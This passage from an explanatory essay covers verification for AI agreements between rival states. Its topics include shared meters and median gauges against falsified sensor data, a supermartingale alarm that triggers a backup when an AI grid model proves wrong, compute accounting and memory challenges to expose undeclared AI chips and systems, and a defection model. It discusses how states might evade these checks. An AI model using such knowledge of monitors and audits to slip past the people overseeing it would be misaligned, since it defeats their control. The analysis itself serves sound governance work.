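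### Meters and alarms

A country could also leave the AI untouched and feed it false data. A digital signature can show which sensor sent a reading, but not whether someone heated the thermometer. Each side can install its own meter on the cable between the two countries. If A reports sending 800 megawatts, B receives 700 and the cable normally loses 2%, something is wrong with a meter or the cable.

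For an important reservoir, the countries could install three gauges, one from each of them and one from a neutral country, and always use the middle reading. If at most one gauge gives false readings, the middle reading equals one of the two accurate ones or falls between them. The safety proof could assume that any one of the three may give false readings. A would want to be sure that B's gauge measures only water, and the workshop summary suggests open-source sensor designs for this. Similar meters on the floodgates would show whether they moved as the policy specified.

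Even data that no one has falsified can contradict the model, and the monitors in Dalrymple's thesis would look for such contradictions. Rivals would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a contradiction. Otherwise, each would interpret unexpected data, such as readings from an unusual winter, in its own favor.

Suppose the model says that the wind fails on 2% to 5% of January evenings. The countries could keep a score that starts at 1 and changes every January evening:

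if the wind fails: multiply the score by 2

if it doesn't: multiply the score by 0.947

The factors compare a failure rate of 10% with the model's maximum of 5%, since 0.10/0.05 = 2 and 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. If the true probability of failure is never above 5%, whatever happened on earlier evenings, the score never rises on average:

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1

The score is therefore a supermartingale, like the one in the battery certificate, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The countries could agree to switch to a simpler backup policy if it does. They can both calculate the score from the same data, and the 1% bound means the threshold isn't arbitrary.

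The alarm is slow when the model is only moderately wrong. If the wind really fails on 30% of evenings, the score typically reaches 100 in about 27 evenings, or within one January. If it fails on 10%, twice the model's maximum, the alarm takes about 220 evenings, or seven Januaries. For a disaster that the model predicts once in a thousand years, there may be no useful observation until the disaster happens.

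The backup controller that Ammann describes for a factory has a similar limit, because the check that triggers it relies on the model and misses the same problems the model misses. An alarm or a backup also gives each country a new way to cheat, since a government that regrets the agreement could falsify readings until the backup takes over and then blame the model.

### Undeclared systems and discovered breaches

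An audit of one system can't detect other systems that a country hasn't declared. B could verify every command the grid policy issues while A trains a cyberattack system in another building.

Petrie and colleagues would address part of this problem with compute accounting, which compares the receipts from a data centre with the total computation its chips could have performed. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 30 days they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the receipts account for 2.3 × 10²⁵, about 11% of the capacity was either idle or used secretly. An auditor could test whether chips are idle by having them fill their memory with random data and respond quickly to queries about it. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of the RAND research institute outlined a proposal that uses such memory challenges.

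This accounting covers only chips that the auditors know about. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the factories that make AI chips and registering every powerful chip. They expect some actors to get hold of unregistered chips anyway, so states would still need inspections, espionage and rewards for whistleblowers. Governments may also want verification before a new generation of hardware is ready. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that rival states could add to existing equipment.

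A side that detects a breach still needs a remedy. Unlike intelligence reports, cryptographic evidence can be shown to any other government without exposing a spy, and that government can check it for itself. But often the only sign of a breach will be a missing proof or a broken seal, which A can blame on a power cut or an earthquake. The grid policy's timer also can't stop the policy early, so the agreement would need a separate procedure for handing control to the backup.

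Hardware could enforce some rules directly. In one version of the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, devices fitted to chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires signatures from several key states or a large majority of all participants. This would make it hard for even a powerful state to abandon the agreement quickly. But some governments may see this as a violation of their sovereignty, and a state that can produce chips could still leave gradually by making new chips without the device.

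If the hardware only verifies, the parties have to deter breaches themselves. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which an agreement is stable if the others detect a breach early enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at or below 75%. The parties also have to see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination, and must not value victory at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation shows why these numbers fit together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, then defecting is worth at most:

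0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

In Dalrymple's 2024 game, by contrast, a lone defector wins 95% of the time, which would raise this value to about 1.28. Verification can make up the difference only if it exposes a secret project while the other side still has time to respond.
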